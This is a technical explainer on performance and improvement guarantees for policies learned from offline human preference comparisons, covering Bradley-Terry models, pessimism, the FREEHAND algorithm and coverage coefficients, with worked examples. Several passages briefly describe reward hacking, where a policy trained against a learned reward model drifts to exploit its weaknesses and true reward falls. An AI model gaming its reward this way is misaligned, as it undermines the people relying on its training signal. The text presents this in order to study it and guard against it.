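# Performance guarantees for policies learned from offline human preferences, and guarantees of improvement over a baseline

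## What would a performance guarantee from preference data say?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's comparisons instead of a numerical score. People look at two pieces of behaviour and mark the one they prefer. From many such marks, an algorithm infers a reward, a number for how good a piece of behaviour is, and then trains the system to earn as much of that reward as it can. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), two groups independently introduced the method in 2011 under the name preference-based reinforcement learning. The name RLHF came later, and large language models made it well known.

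A performance guarantee for such a system is a theorem about how well the trained system does by the standard people applied when making their comparisons. This standard never appears in the data as a number, but two kinds of theorem still exist. One bounds how far the trained system falls short of some good alternative, and the other bounds the chance that it is worse than what the user already had.

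### Policies, performance and data

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a robot, the situation is the state of its body and surroundings, and one run of the policy produces a trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a response. The model writes its response token by token, but *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) follows common practice and treats the finished response as a single action. This simplification loses little, because the only state is the text so far and each new token extends it in a known way.

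The performance of a policy π is the true reward it earns on average:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r^*(x,y)\big].$$

Here x is a prompt from the distribution ρ, y is a response from the policy, and r* is the true reward, which by assumption guides the people who compare and which no algorithm observes. For a robot, a trajectory τ takes the place of prompt and response. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let r* depend on the trajectory as a whole, without splitting it into a sum of rewards for single steps. That suits text, where people usually judge the complete answer. (Definitions of J vary a little. Song and colleagues subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, typically the model before preference training; Zhan and colleagues use the plain expected reward, as in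 the formula.)

Offline preference data are a fixed set of N records. Each record holds two responses to the same prompt, or two trajectories, and a label for which one a person preferred. The responses came from a data-collecting policy, which may be the policy now in use, an older one, or a mixture of several models.

### From reward to choice

To infer anything about r* from the labels, an algorithm needs an assumption about how reward produces choices. Zhan and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring τ₁ to τ₀ depends only on the difference in reward:

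$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_0)=\Phi\big(r^*(\tau_1)-r^*(\tau_0)\big),$$

where Φ, the link function, is an increasing curve from 0 to 1. The usual choice is the logistic curve σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Under it, two responses with equal reward split people's votes evenly. A lead of 1 in reward wins 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 wins 95%. People may therefore choose the worse response, and the model treats such choices as noise of a known shape.

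A small example makes the later statements concrete. One prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, with true rewards 0, 0.4 and −1. The baseline policy, the one already in use, always gives a, so its performance is 0. The best policy always gives b and has performance 0.4. The dataset holds 1,000 comparisons of a with b and only 4 of a with c. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

$$P(b \text{ beats } a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.4}}\approx 0.60,\qquad P(c \text{ beats } a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{1}}\approx 0.27.$$

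In a typical dataset, b wins about 599 of its 1,000 comparisons and c wins one of its four. An algorithm receives only these counts, not the numbers 0, 0.4 and −1.

### What the comparisons leave open

Adding 10 to all three rewards leaves their differences unchanged, and therefore the choice probabilities too, so no quantity of labels could distinguish the rewards 0, 0.4 and −1 from 10, 10.4 and 9. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), states that "only reward differences are statistically identifiable from pairwise data." With many prompts, a different constant k(x) can be added to the rewards for each prompt x, because people compare responses to the same prompt.

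This does not affect the choice between policies. Adding k(x) to r*(x, y) changes every policy's performance by the same amount, the average of k(x) over prompts, so the amount cancels in any difference J(π) − J(π′). Theorists deal with the free constant in one of two ways. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, fix it by convention, requiring the reward parameters to sum to zero, which in the example would turn the rewards into 0.2, 0.6 and −0.8. Zhan and colleagues leave it free and subtract the reward of a fixed reference distribution from that of each candidate policy, so their algorithm uses only differences.

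Trajectories bring a further ambiguity, which also turns out to be harmless for ranking policies in the same environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories would determine. They found that one can move reward from step to step without changing any comparison. Take a function Φ̃ of the state that has the same value k in every starting state, and add γΦ̃(s′) − Φ̃(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel one another in sequence and leave only −k. So again every trajectory shifts by one constant, and so does every J. (If people could also compare a piece of behaviour with an empty one, whose reward is zero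 by definition, the constant itself would be settled. Preference datasets rarely contain anything like that.)

The size of a difference in reward can be inferred from the noise in people's choices. b's 60% share of the votes implies a lead of 0.4, while a 73% share would imply a lead of 1. As Skalse and colleagues observe, error-free choices would contain less information in this respect, since they would show only that b is above a and a above c. That order is not enough to judge a policy that gives b 80% of the time and c 20%. With the true rewards, its performance is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.12, which is better than the baseline. If c were worth −5, the order would be the same but the performance would be −0.68.

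Inferring the size of a lead from vote shares depends on the exact shape of the link function. Zhu and colleagues mention in a footnote that all rewards can be divided by a temperature, which measures how erratically people choose, and they set it to 1. With a temperature of 2, the same 60% would correspond to a lead of 0.8. Rescaling all rewards this way changes how much better one policy is than another, but not which one is better, so a guarantee such as "within 0.1 of the best" has meaning only in the units set by the assumed link function.

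Finally, identifying rewards up to a constant requires that comparisons connect the responses. Nobody in the example compared b with c, but the difference between their rewards, 1.4, follows from the comparisons of each with a. Without the four comparisons of a with c, the reward of c could be anything.

### Two meanings of "offline"

"No further interaction" can mean that people give no new labels, or that nobody runs the policy again. The literature uses "offline" for both, though in practice one can hold without the other.

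*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning (2021)* describes a robot-learning method that needs new preference labels but no new runs. It asks an expert to compare segments of stored trajectories, fits a reward to the answers, and then learns a policy from the stored data. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning (2024)* studies the same setting theoretically, and its bound reduces to that of Zhan and colleagues when the algorithm asks for no labels beyond a fixed initial set.

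Language-model training usually generates new text without collecting new human labels. In what Song and colleagues call online RLHF, a reward model learns from a fixed set of labels and then scores fresh responses generated by the policy. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly on the stored pairs, uses neither new labels nor new samples. Song's "online" method and the "offline" setting of Zhan and colleagues can therefore use the same human data. The first algorithm of Zhan and colleagues even assumes that one can compute how any candidate policy would behave, and for text one can sample from the policy.

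Whether fresh runs are acceptable depends on their consequences. A language model can write a million answers that no one reads or acts on, using only computing time. But a robot trying out a half-trained policy may break something, and a new dosing rule would have to be tried on patients. Where fresh runs are unacceptable, the algorithm must also estimate from the stored data how the world responds to actions, and Zhan and colleagues' bound gains a second term for the errors in that estimate.

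Fresh runs without labels show what a policy does, but not how good its behaviour is. Even if a model produced response c a million times, the evidence about the reward of c would still be four comparisons.

### The two statements

A suboptimality bound compares the learned policy π̂ with a target policy:

$$\Pr\big[\,J(\pi_{\text{target}})-J(\hat\pi)\le\varepsilon\,\big]\ge 1-\delta .$$

Zhan and colleagues state their main theorem in this form. Zhu and colleagues use the optimal policy as the target and note that the same bound holds for any other policy. The target is used only in the analysis, so the user does not have to know it or be able to run it. The user picks the failure probability δ, and the data determine ε, which shrinks as comparisons accumulate and grows when the data represent the target's behaviour poorly. If the target in the example is the policy that always gives b,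 an ε of 0.1 means that the learned policy's performance is at least 0.3.

An improvement guarantee compares the returned policy with a baseline that the user supplies:

$$\Pr\big[\,J(\pi_{\text{returned}})\ge J(\pi_{\text{baseline}})\,\big]\ge 1-\delta .$$

The guarantee builds on an earlier result for data with observed rewards. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user chooses a performance level and a δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that level with probability at most δ. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) extends this to preference data. The user chooses any initial policy, and the algorithm returns a worse one with probability at most δ. The user has to choose a policy instead of a level because comparisons don't determine the additive constant in J, so no set of them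 could certify that a policy scores "at least 0.3". The claim that a policy does at least as well as the baseline depends only on the difference between their values of J, where the constant cancels.

Some papers use a weaker version. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy (2019)* requires only that, with the same probability of 1 − δ, the new policy falls no more than a small slack below the baseline. An algorithm that always returns the baseline satisfies the strict version but is useless. For that reason, *Policy Learning with Abstention (2025)* reports both the mistake rate (how often the method returns a policy worse than the baseline) and the improvement rate (how often it returns a strictly better one) in its experiments. The guarantee limits only the mistake rate.

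### What δ measures

In both statements, the probability is over datasets. The same people, shown the same 1,004 pairs on another day, would have produced somewhat different labels, which may lead the algorithm to a different policy. A δ of 0.05 means that the probability of getting a dataset that leads to a policy that falls short of the guaranteed performance is at most 5%.

With only four comparisons of a with c, the result depends heavily on chance. Response c wins each comparison with probability 0.27, so over repeated collections it would win none of the four 29% of the time, one 42% of the time, two 23% of the time, and three or four about 6% of the time. When c wins three or four, the labels make the worst response look like the best of the three. Chance matters much less in the 1,000 comparisons of a with b, where b's share of the votes stays within about three percentage points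 of 60% in 95% of collections.

δ therefore describes the algorithm more than any policy it produces. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations (2020)* defines a safe algorithm by the probability that it proposes a policy below the required level, and treats "this policy is safe" as a statement about one's belief given the data. Once the labels have been collected, the returned policy either is worse than the baseline or it isn't. A company that reruns such an algorithm every month on fresh data, with δ at 0.05, could get a bad policy as often as about once in twenty months. δ also doesn't limit how bad that policy is. In the example, it could be the one that always gives c.

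J is an average, so a guarantee about J permits individual outputs that are as bad as the reward allows. The other common misreading is therefore to take 1 − δ as the share of good outputs. A policy that gives b 72% of the time and c 28% has performance 0.72 × 0.4 − 0.28 × 1 = 0.008. It satisfies the improvement guarantee even though more than a quarter of its answers are the worst response. A suboptimality bound with ε = 0.1 is stricter in this case but still allows c about 7% of the time. A smaller δ doesn't help, because it only makes the statement about the average more reliable.

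The average also runs over prompts. A new policy may gain 0.1 on nine prompts in ten, lose 0.8 on the tenth, and still come out 0.01 ahead on average. If the prompts it does worse on become more common after deployment, it can fall behind the baseline. The same restriction applies to guarantees about a cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints (2025)* bounds a mean cost, and its guarantee assumes that prompts in deployment follow the training distribution. Users who care about rare disasters would have to include them in the reward, with enough weight to move the mean, or use a different kind of guarantee.

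### Why ordinary training comes with neither

Standard RLHF, as Liu and colleagues describe it, fits the reward that best explains the comparisons and then searches for a policy that scores highly on it. The search doesn't account for how many comparisons each estimate is based on. In the example this usually works, because the best-fitting reward puts b about 0.4 above a and c about 1.1 below a. But in the 6% of datasets where c wins at least three of its four comparisons, the fitted reward puts c at least 1.1 above a, the search selects c, and performance drops to −1. This 6% chance already exceeds a δ of 0.05.

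The problem gets much worse with more responses. Suppose there were fifty responses like c, each with four comparisons against a. The chance that at least one wins three or more is about 96%, and a search for the highest fitted reward will find that one. A language model has vastly more than fifty possible answers to a prompt, and no one has compared most of them with anything. The fitted reward does generalise between similar answers, which helps, though how much is hard to know in advance. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with only four actions and prove that the policy maximising the best-fitting reward falls short of the optimum by at least 0.1 on average, for every number of comparisons above one. They connect this result with an earlier experimental finding that true reward first rises and then falls as a policy is trained further against a learned reward model.

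Developers usually address this problem with a penalty that keeps the trained policy near the reference policy. Liu and colleagues explain that without it the policy may drift and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. The penalty makes bad outcomes less likely, but in the standard procedure developers tune its weight, which isn't tied to any ε or δ. Tse and colleagues write that conventional methods have "an unacceptably high probability of returning poorly performing policies." To obtain either statement, an algorithm has to count thin evidence against a policy. It can do so while choosing a policy, through pessimism, which means preferring the policy whose worst performance over all rewards that fit the data is highest. It can also do so afterwards, by running a safety test on one candidate with data held back for that purpose.

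## How can a fixed set of comparisons guarantee a good policy?

In one of the unlucky 6% of datasets from the three-response example, b wins 599 of its 1,000 comparisons with a, and c, the worst response, wins three of its four comparisons with a. The best-fitting reward puts b 0.40 above a and c 1.10 above a, so a policy that maximises this reward returns c.

The estimate of 1.10 is the best that four comparisons allow. The problem comes from maximising over estimates of very unequal precision. Ordinary classification mostly avoids this problem. With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's error rate on n labelled examples is within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of its true error rate (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*). This bound is the same for every classifier because every example tests every classifier, so one can pick the classifier with the lowest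 measured error and lose little. But a comparison of a with b contains no information about c, so the estimate for c can be far off even when the estimate for b is good.

### Choosing by lower bounds

The repair is to rank responses by how good they are at the least. Suppose the true chance that c beats a is p. Then c wins three or more of four comparisons with probability 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, which equals 5% at p ≈ 0.249. Under the Bradley-Terry model this p corresponds to a lead over a of −1.11, and that is the 95% lower bound for c. The same calculation for 599 wins in 1,000 gives p ≈ 0.573 and a lower bound of 0.29 for b. Response a has a lead of exactly 0 over itself. The highest of the three values belongs to b, so b is what the algorithm returns. (Mixing responses doesn't help, since the lower bound for a mixture is an average of these three values.)

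This is the simplest form of pessimism. It works because an underestimate may make the algorithm miss a good response, while an overestimate may make it select the worst one.

Each of the two bounds fails in up to 5% of datasets, so at least one of them could fail in up to 10%. To keep the total at 5%, we can allow 2.5% for each, which lowers the bounds to 0.27 for b and −1.42 for c and still leaves b as the choice. The correction remains tolerable with many responses. With fifty responses like c there are 51 bounds, and each may fail about 0.1% of the time. The bound for b drops to 0.20, but even a response that has won all four of its comparisons gets −1.54. Plain maximisation chose wrongly in about 96% of such datasets, while pessimism almost always returns b.

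Pessimism can miss a better response that has few comparisons. If the true reward of c were 3, c would win all four of its comparisons 82% of the time. Even then, its corrected lower bound would be only −0.42, so pessimism would return b, which performs 2.6 worse. No outcome of four comparisons can raise c's lower bound above a, so any guarantee relative to the policy that always gives c is weak. The guarantee relative to b is strong because b has 1,000 comparisons.

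### Linear rewards

A language model has too many possible responses to bound them one at a time, and most of them appear in no comparison. A useful theorem therefore needs a model of reward that lets evidence about one response inform estimates for others. Researchers had already developed pessimism for offline reinforcement learning with observed rewards. Two papers from 2023 first applied it to preferences, and later work refines their approach. Zhu and colleagues treated rewards that are linear in known features, and Zhan and colleagues extended the idea to general classes of reward functions.

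In the linear model, the reward of response y to prompt x is θ·φ(x, y). The feature vector φ(x, y) has d entries and length at most L, and the unknown parameter vector θ has length at most B. For a language model, φ usually comes from the pretrained network with its last layer removed. Zhu and colleagues simplify the problem by holding φ fixed, whereas developers normally continue to train the whole network while fitting the reward.

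The estimator θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood one, the parameter vector under which the observed labels are most probable. Its precision depends on which feature differences the data contain. Write zᵢ for the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in record i, and collect these differences in a matrix:

$$\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N z_i z_i^\top+\lambda I .$$

The small term λI makes the matrix invertible when the comparisons leave some directions untouched. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

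$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}\le f,\qquad f=C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2N}+\lambda B^2},$$

where ‖u‖_Σ = √(uᵀΣu), C is a universal constant, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward differences, which run from −2LB to 2LB. (The lemma in their paper has LB in the formula for γ, but its proof needs 2LB.)

The proof uses the slope and curvature of the average log-likelihood. At the true θ*, the slope is an average of N independent terms with mean zero, so its size is about √((d + log(1/δ))/N). The curvature is at least γ in the directions that the comparisons measure. The peak is therefore close to θ*, at a distance of about the slope divided by the curvature. This distance gives the radius f, up to the correction for λ.

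All parameter vectors within this distance of θ̂ form an ellipsoid, which is narrow in directions with many comparisons and long in directions with few. It serves as the confidence set. For each policy π, the algorithm takes the lowest performance over the ellipsoid. With φ̄_π for the average feature vector of the policy's responses, and v for a fixed reference vector, this minimum has a closed form:

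$$\hat J(\pi)=(\bar\phi_\pi-v)^\top\hat\theta\;-\;f\,\|\bar\phi_\pi-v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} .$$

The first term is the usual estimate, and the second is a penalty for having little evidence. In the three-response example, if each response has its own feature and v is the feature vector of a, the penalty is about 1.00 × f for the policy that always gives b and 15.8 × f for the one that always gives c, a ratio of √(1000/4).

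The algorithm returns the policy with the highest Ĵ. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 2f\,\|\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

and one can replace the optimal policy π* by any other target. (Their statement absorbs the factor 2 into C.) The right-hand side contains the features of the target but none of the learned policy's. It therefore doesn't matter how badly the data represent the thousands of other policies that the search considered.

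The bound can be worthless without the vector v. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so comparisons measure only the second entry of θ. With v = 0, the penalty also includes uncertainty about the first entry, and it grows without limit as λ shrinks. That uncertainty is irrelevant because both actions share the first feature. Setting v = (1, 0) removes it and reduces the factor that multiplies f to at most 1. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

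Labellers often rank K responses instead of comparing two. The reward model for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences, was fitted to the K(K − 1)/2 pairs in each ranking. Pairs from the same ranking depend on one another, but the guarantee still holds with N as the number of rankings. Fitting the model to whole rankings uses the data more efficiently as N grows, and it gave a smaller estimation error than fitting to pairs in simulations with K = 4 and K = 9.

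### A case in which more data do not help maximisation

The four-action problem of Zhu and colleagues, which defeats plain maximisation, has the true parameters θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | N − 1 with action 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | N − 1 with action 1, one with action 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with action 2 |
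| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

Only one comparison, between action 2 and action 3, gives information about the first parameter. Action 2 is worse by 1, but it wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted first parameter is typically positive, which ranks action 1 above action 4 and action 2 above action 3. The maximising policy then chooses action 1 or 2, and either is at least 1 worse than action 4. More comparisons of action 1 with action 2 can't correct this, because those two actions have the same first feature.

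The theorem covers every N above 1, but the written proof assumes N > 500 to control the other comparisons. The proof gives an average loss of at least 0.26 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.13. A simulation covers smaller datasets, with N between 10 and 500 and 100 repetitions at each size. The estimate θ̂ converged in the Σ-distance and the pessimistic policy's loss went towards zero, but the maximising policy did not become good.

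Pessimism succeeds here even though no comparison included action 4. The features of action 4 equal the difference between those of actions 1 and 2, so N − 1 comparisons measure its reward relative to action 3. The factor in its penalty is close to 1, and f shrinks like 1/√N. For actions 1 and 2, the factor grows like √N, which cancels the shrinking of f. Their penalty rightly stays as large as it was at the start, because only one comparison provides evidence on the first parameter.

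### FREEHAND, line by line

The ellipsoid relies on the reward being linear in its parameters. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues' bound on the estimation error has an additional term for how strongly the reward function curves in its parameters. This term doesn't vanish as N grows, and they left removing it as an open problem. Zhan and colleagues avoid the difficulty by building the confidence set directly from the likelihood, without reference to parameters. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, takes a dataset, a class 𝒢 of candidate reward functions, a slack ζ, a reference distribution μ_ref over trajectories, and the dynamics of the environment. For a language model, a trajectory is a prompt with its response, and the dynamics are trivial.

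**Maximum likelihood.** The algorithm finds the candidate r̂ under which the observed labels are most probable:

$$\hat r=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal G}\;\sum_{n=1}^N\log P_r(o_n\mid\tau_n^0,\tau_n^1),$$

where oₙ is the label of the n-th pair and P_r is its probability if r were the true reward. Ordinary RLHF fits its reward in the same way.

**Confidence set.** The algorithm keeps every candidate whose log-likelihood is within ζ of the maximum:

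$$\mathcal R=\Big\{r\in\mathcal G:\;\sum_{n}\log P_r(o_n\mid\cdot)\;\ge\;\sum_{n}\log P_{\hat r}(o_n\mid\cdot)-\zeta\Big\}.$$

For example, if the reward of a is fixed at 0 and the rewards of b and c can each take one of 100 values, from −5 to 4.9 in steps of 0.1, there are 10,000 candidates. For this finite class and δ = 0.05, a slack of log(10,000/0.05) ≈ 12.2 is enough, as the proof below shows. In the unlucky dataset, the rewards in the surviving candidates range from 0.1 to 0.7 for b and from −4.8 to 4.9 for c, which is nearly the whole grid.

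**Max-min planning.** The algorithm returns

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;G(\pi;r),\qquad G(\pi;r)=J(\pi;r)-\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)],$$

where J(π; r) is the performance of π if r were the true reward. G is thus the lead of π over the reference distribution. With a as the reference, the worst-case leads in the example are 0 for the policy that always gives a, 0.1 for b and −4.8 for c. FREEHAND returns b. The margin is smaller than with the exact bounds computed earlier, which gave 0.27 for b, because a slack that has to work for 10,000 arbitrary candidates can't exploit the simple structure of this problem.

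The subtracted term serves the same purpose as the vector v in the linear case. The grid fixed the reward of a at 0, but a neural network leaves the additive constant free. If rewards have no lower limit, the set contains copies of each candidate shifted arbitrarily far down, so the worst-case performance of every policy is minus infinity. A lower limit helps only partly. If rewards must be at least 0 and nothing is subtracted, the worst case is 0 both for always giving a and for always giving c, although the labels allow c to be 4.8 below a. Subtracting the reference term cancels the constant, so the worst case reflects that gap again.

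Zhan and colleagues recommend the distribution μ₁ of the second trajectory in each stored pair as the reference. If μ₁ isn't known exactly, one can average over the stored trajectories, which adds an error of order √(log(1/δ)/N) to the bound. The planning step is hard to compute in general, so practical algorithms replace it with something easier.

### The theorem

For any target policy, Zhan and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

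$$J(\pi_{\text{target}})-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;C_r\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log\!\big(\mathcal N(1/N)/\delta\big)}{N}} .$$

The bound shrinks like 1/√N, apart from a logarithmic factor, where N is the number of comparisons. Four times as many comparisons therefore roughly halve it. The failure probability δ appears only inside the logarithm, so making δ much smaller increases the bound only slightly.

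The bracketing number, 𝒩(1/N), measures the size of the reward class. It is the number of pairs of upper and lower curves, at most 1/N apart, needed to enclose the choice probabilities of every candidate. It has the same role as the number 10,000 in the grid, and it is often finite even when the class is infinite. For linear rewards with d features, its logarithm is at most of order d log(BRN), where R bounds the length of a trajectory's feature vector. The bound then has the same form as that of Zhu and colleagues, up to logarithmic factors.

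κ is one over the smallest slope of the link function between −r_max and r_max, where all rewards lie between 0 and r_max. For the logistic curve, κ = 2 + e^{r_max} + e^{−r_max}, which is about 5 for r_max = 1 and 150 for r_max = 5. It enters because labels contain little information about the size of large leads. A lead of 5 wins 99.3% of comparisons and a lead of 6 wins 99.8%, and telling these apart takes a great many labels.

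C_r is the coverage coefficient. For a candidate r, let

$$e_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)=\big(r^*(\tau^0)-r^*(\tau^1)\big)-\big(r(\tau^0)-r(\tau^1)\big)$$

be its error about the difference between two trajectories. Then

$$C_r=\sup_{r\in\mathcal G}\;\frac{\mathbb E_{\tau^0\sim\pi_{\text{target}},\,\tau^1\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[e_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\tau^0\sim\mu_0,\,\tau^1\sim\mu_1}\big[e_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)^2\big]}},$$

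or 0 if this is negative. The numerator is the error that matters for judging the target against the reference. The denominator is the typical error on pairs like those in the dataset, whose two members come from the distributions μ₀ and μ₁. C_r is large if some candidate can be nearly right on the data and badly wrong about the target. In the example it is 1.00 when the target always gives b and 15.8 when it always gives c, the same values as in the linear formula. If the reference distribution is itself the target, the numerator is zero for every candidate, a fact that matters for comparisons with a baseline.

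The last symbol, c, is a universal constant. The paper gives no value for it or for the constant in its formula for ζ, so nobody can calculate ε for a given dataset from this theorem alone. C_r also can't be calculated in practice, because it involves the true reward. The theorem establishes which quantities the shortfall depends on and how fast it falls. In applications, practitioners tune ζ, and the stated probability then no longer follows from the proof.

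### Why the theorem holds

The proof has three steps.

**The true reward is in the confidence set.** If r* generates the labels, then for any fixed candidate r, the ratio of the observed labels' probability under r to their probability under r* has expected value 1. For a single comparison, the expectation is the sum over both labels of P_{r*} times P_r/P_{r*}, which equals the sum of the two P_r values, or 1. The comparisons are independent, so the product of their ratios also has expectation 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean 1 exceeds M/δ with probability at most δ/M, so the chance that any of the M candidates has a ratio above M/δ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the ratio for r̂ is at most M/δ, which puts the log-likelihood of r* within log(M/δ) of the maximum, the source of the earlier 12.2, and r* is in the set. For infinite classes, Zhan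 and colleagues apply the same argument to the upper curves of the brackets, whose ratios have an expected value of at most (1 + 1/N)^N, which is less than e.

In the unlucky dataset, the best-fitting reward gives c a lead of 1.10 instead of −1, but its log-likelihood is only about 2 higher than the true reward's. Three lucky wins are enough to stop the true reward from fitting best, but nowhere near enough to exclude it from the set.

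**The learned policy beats the target in the worst case.** Write V(π) for the minimum of G(π; r) over the confidence set. Because r* is in the set, G(π̂; r*) ≥ V(π̂). Because π̂ maximises V, V(π̂) ≥ V(π_target). The reference term cancels in the difference between two policies, so

$$J(\pi_{\text{target}})-J(\hat\pi)=G(\pi_{\text{target}};r^*)-G(\hat\pi;r^*)\;\le\;G(\pi_{\text{target}};r^*)-V(\pi_{\text{target}}).$$

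The right-hand side no longer contains the learned policy. It measures only how far the target's worst-case value is below its true value. In the grid example with b as the target, this gap is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

Repeating the calculation for plain maximisation shows the benefit of pessimism. If π̂ maximises performance under r̂, the shortfall is at most the underestimate of the target plus the overestimate of π̂. Good data on the target keep the underestimate small, but the overestimate depends on which policy the search finds, and the search tends to select policies with large overestimates. For c in the unlucky dataset, the overestimate is 1.10 − (−1) = 2.10.

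**The remaining error is coverage times fitting error.** Let r be the candidate that is worst for the target. The gap G(π_target; r*) − G(π_target; r) is the average of e_r over trajectories from the target and the reference, which is the numerator of the coverage coefficient. By definition, this gap is at most C_r times the typical error of r on pairs like those in the data. A lemma from earlier work on maximum likelihood bounds this error. With high probability, the choice probabilities under every candidate in the confidence set have a mean squared difference from those under r* of order at most log(𝒩(1/N)/δ)/N. Since the link function has a slope of at least 1/κ, a difference in probability implies a difference in reward at most κ times as large. Taking the square root and multiplying by C_r gives the theorem. The first step and the lemma each have a failure probability of δ/2.

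### Where the assumptions enter

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| Realizability: the true reward is in the class 𝒢 | In showing that r* survives in the confidence set. Without it, the worst case over the set need not be a lower bound on true performance. |
| Known link function | In every likelihood, including the ratio with expected value 1, and again when converting choice probabilities into rewards. |
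| Independent pairs from fixed distributions | In multiplying the expectations of separate comparisons, and in carrying the fit from the stored pairs over to new pairs of the same kind. |
| Bounded rewards | In keeping κ finite. |
| Known dynamics | In the planning step, which needs J(π; r) for every policy and every candidate. |

Realizability and the known link function are the hardest assumptions to justify, because nobody can check either directly when the true reward is hidden. Boundedness is needed because, if c wins all four of its comparisons in the example, the likelihood keeps rising as c's reward increases, and no finite value fits best. A bound on the rewards prevents this, and κ grows exponentially with the bound.

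The assumption about dynamics is the easiest to relax. For a robot or a patient, where it would fail, Zhan and colleagues add a second confidence set. From the 2N stored trajectories, the algorithm fits the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and keeps all transition models that fit nearly as well as the best one. The planning step then takes the worst case over rewards and transition models together. The bound gains the term

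$$H\,r_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{c\,C_P^2\,\log(H\mathcal N_P(1/N)/\delta)}{N}},$$

where H is the number of steps in a trajectory, 𝒩_P measures the size of the class of transition models, and C_P is a coverage coefficient for transitions. C_P only requires that the data contain the individual states and actions the target visits, even though people judged whole trajectories. The proof has the same structure, with realizability now also needed for the transition models.

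### Comparisons of single actions

People can also compare two actions in one state, judging each by the total reward that would follow if all later actions were optimal. This total is given by the optimal Q-function, Q*. These comparisons don't require anyone to read whole trajectories, but they make pessimism harder to apply. Zhu and colleagues point out that a pessimistic planner needs a lower bound on the value of each policy it considers, while these labels give information only about the value under optimal continuation. They obtain a guarantee when the data cover all directions well and leave the case of partial coverage open.

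Zhan and colleagues close part of this gap without pessimism. Their algorithm for such data estimates the advantage of each action, meaning how far its Q* lies below that of the best action in the same state, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. This plain maximisation is safe under two further assumptions. First, states where the best action is only slightly better than the next best must be rare along the optimal policy's path, so that small errors seldom change the choice. Second, one of the two actions in each pair must come from a distribution that gives every available action some probability, so that no action has as little evidence as c had in the example. The data need to cover only the states that the optimal policy visits.

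When the best action is always better than the others by at least a fixed margin, the shortfall decreases like 1/N, faster than the 1/√N of FREEHAND. The constant κ can also be far smaller, because it depends on the largest advantage instead of the largest total reward, and a single action often changes the total only slightly. Whoever collects the data can make one action in each pair random, but existing datasets, such as logs of ordinary chatbot responses, usually don't meet that condition.

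## What must the data cover, and how many comparisons are needed?

The bound for FREEHAND, the pessimistic algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, contains the coverage coefficient C_r, which depends on the class of reward functions as well as on the data. Simpler coefficients compare only probabilities, and they make it easier to see what a dataset has to contain. Let d^π(τ) be the probability that a policy π produces the trajectory τ, and μ₀(τ) the probability of τ among the first members of the stored pairs. Coverage of one target policy by whole trajectories is

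$$C_{\text{tr}}(\pi)=\max_{\tau}\frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{\mu_0(\tau)} .$$

In the three-response example, c appears in 4 of the 1,004 pairs, so the policy that always gives c has C_tr = 1,004/4 = 251. Zhan and colleagues show that C_r is at most √C_tr when the second responses in the pairs serve as the reference. Here C_r equals √C_tr, since √251 ≈ 15.8, the value of C_r found earlier for c.

Coverage of all policies is the largest C_tr that any policy has:

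$$C_{\text{all}}=\max_{\pi}C_{\text{tr}}(\pi).$$

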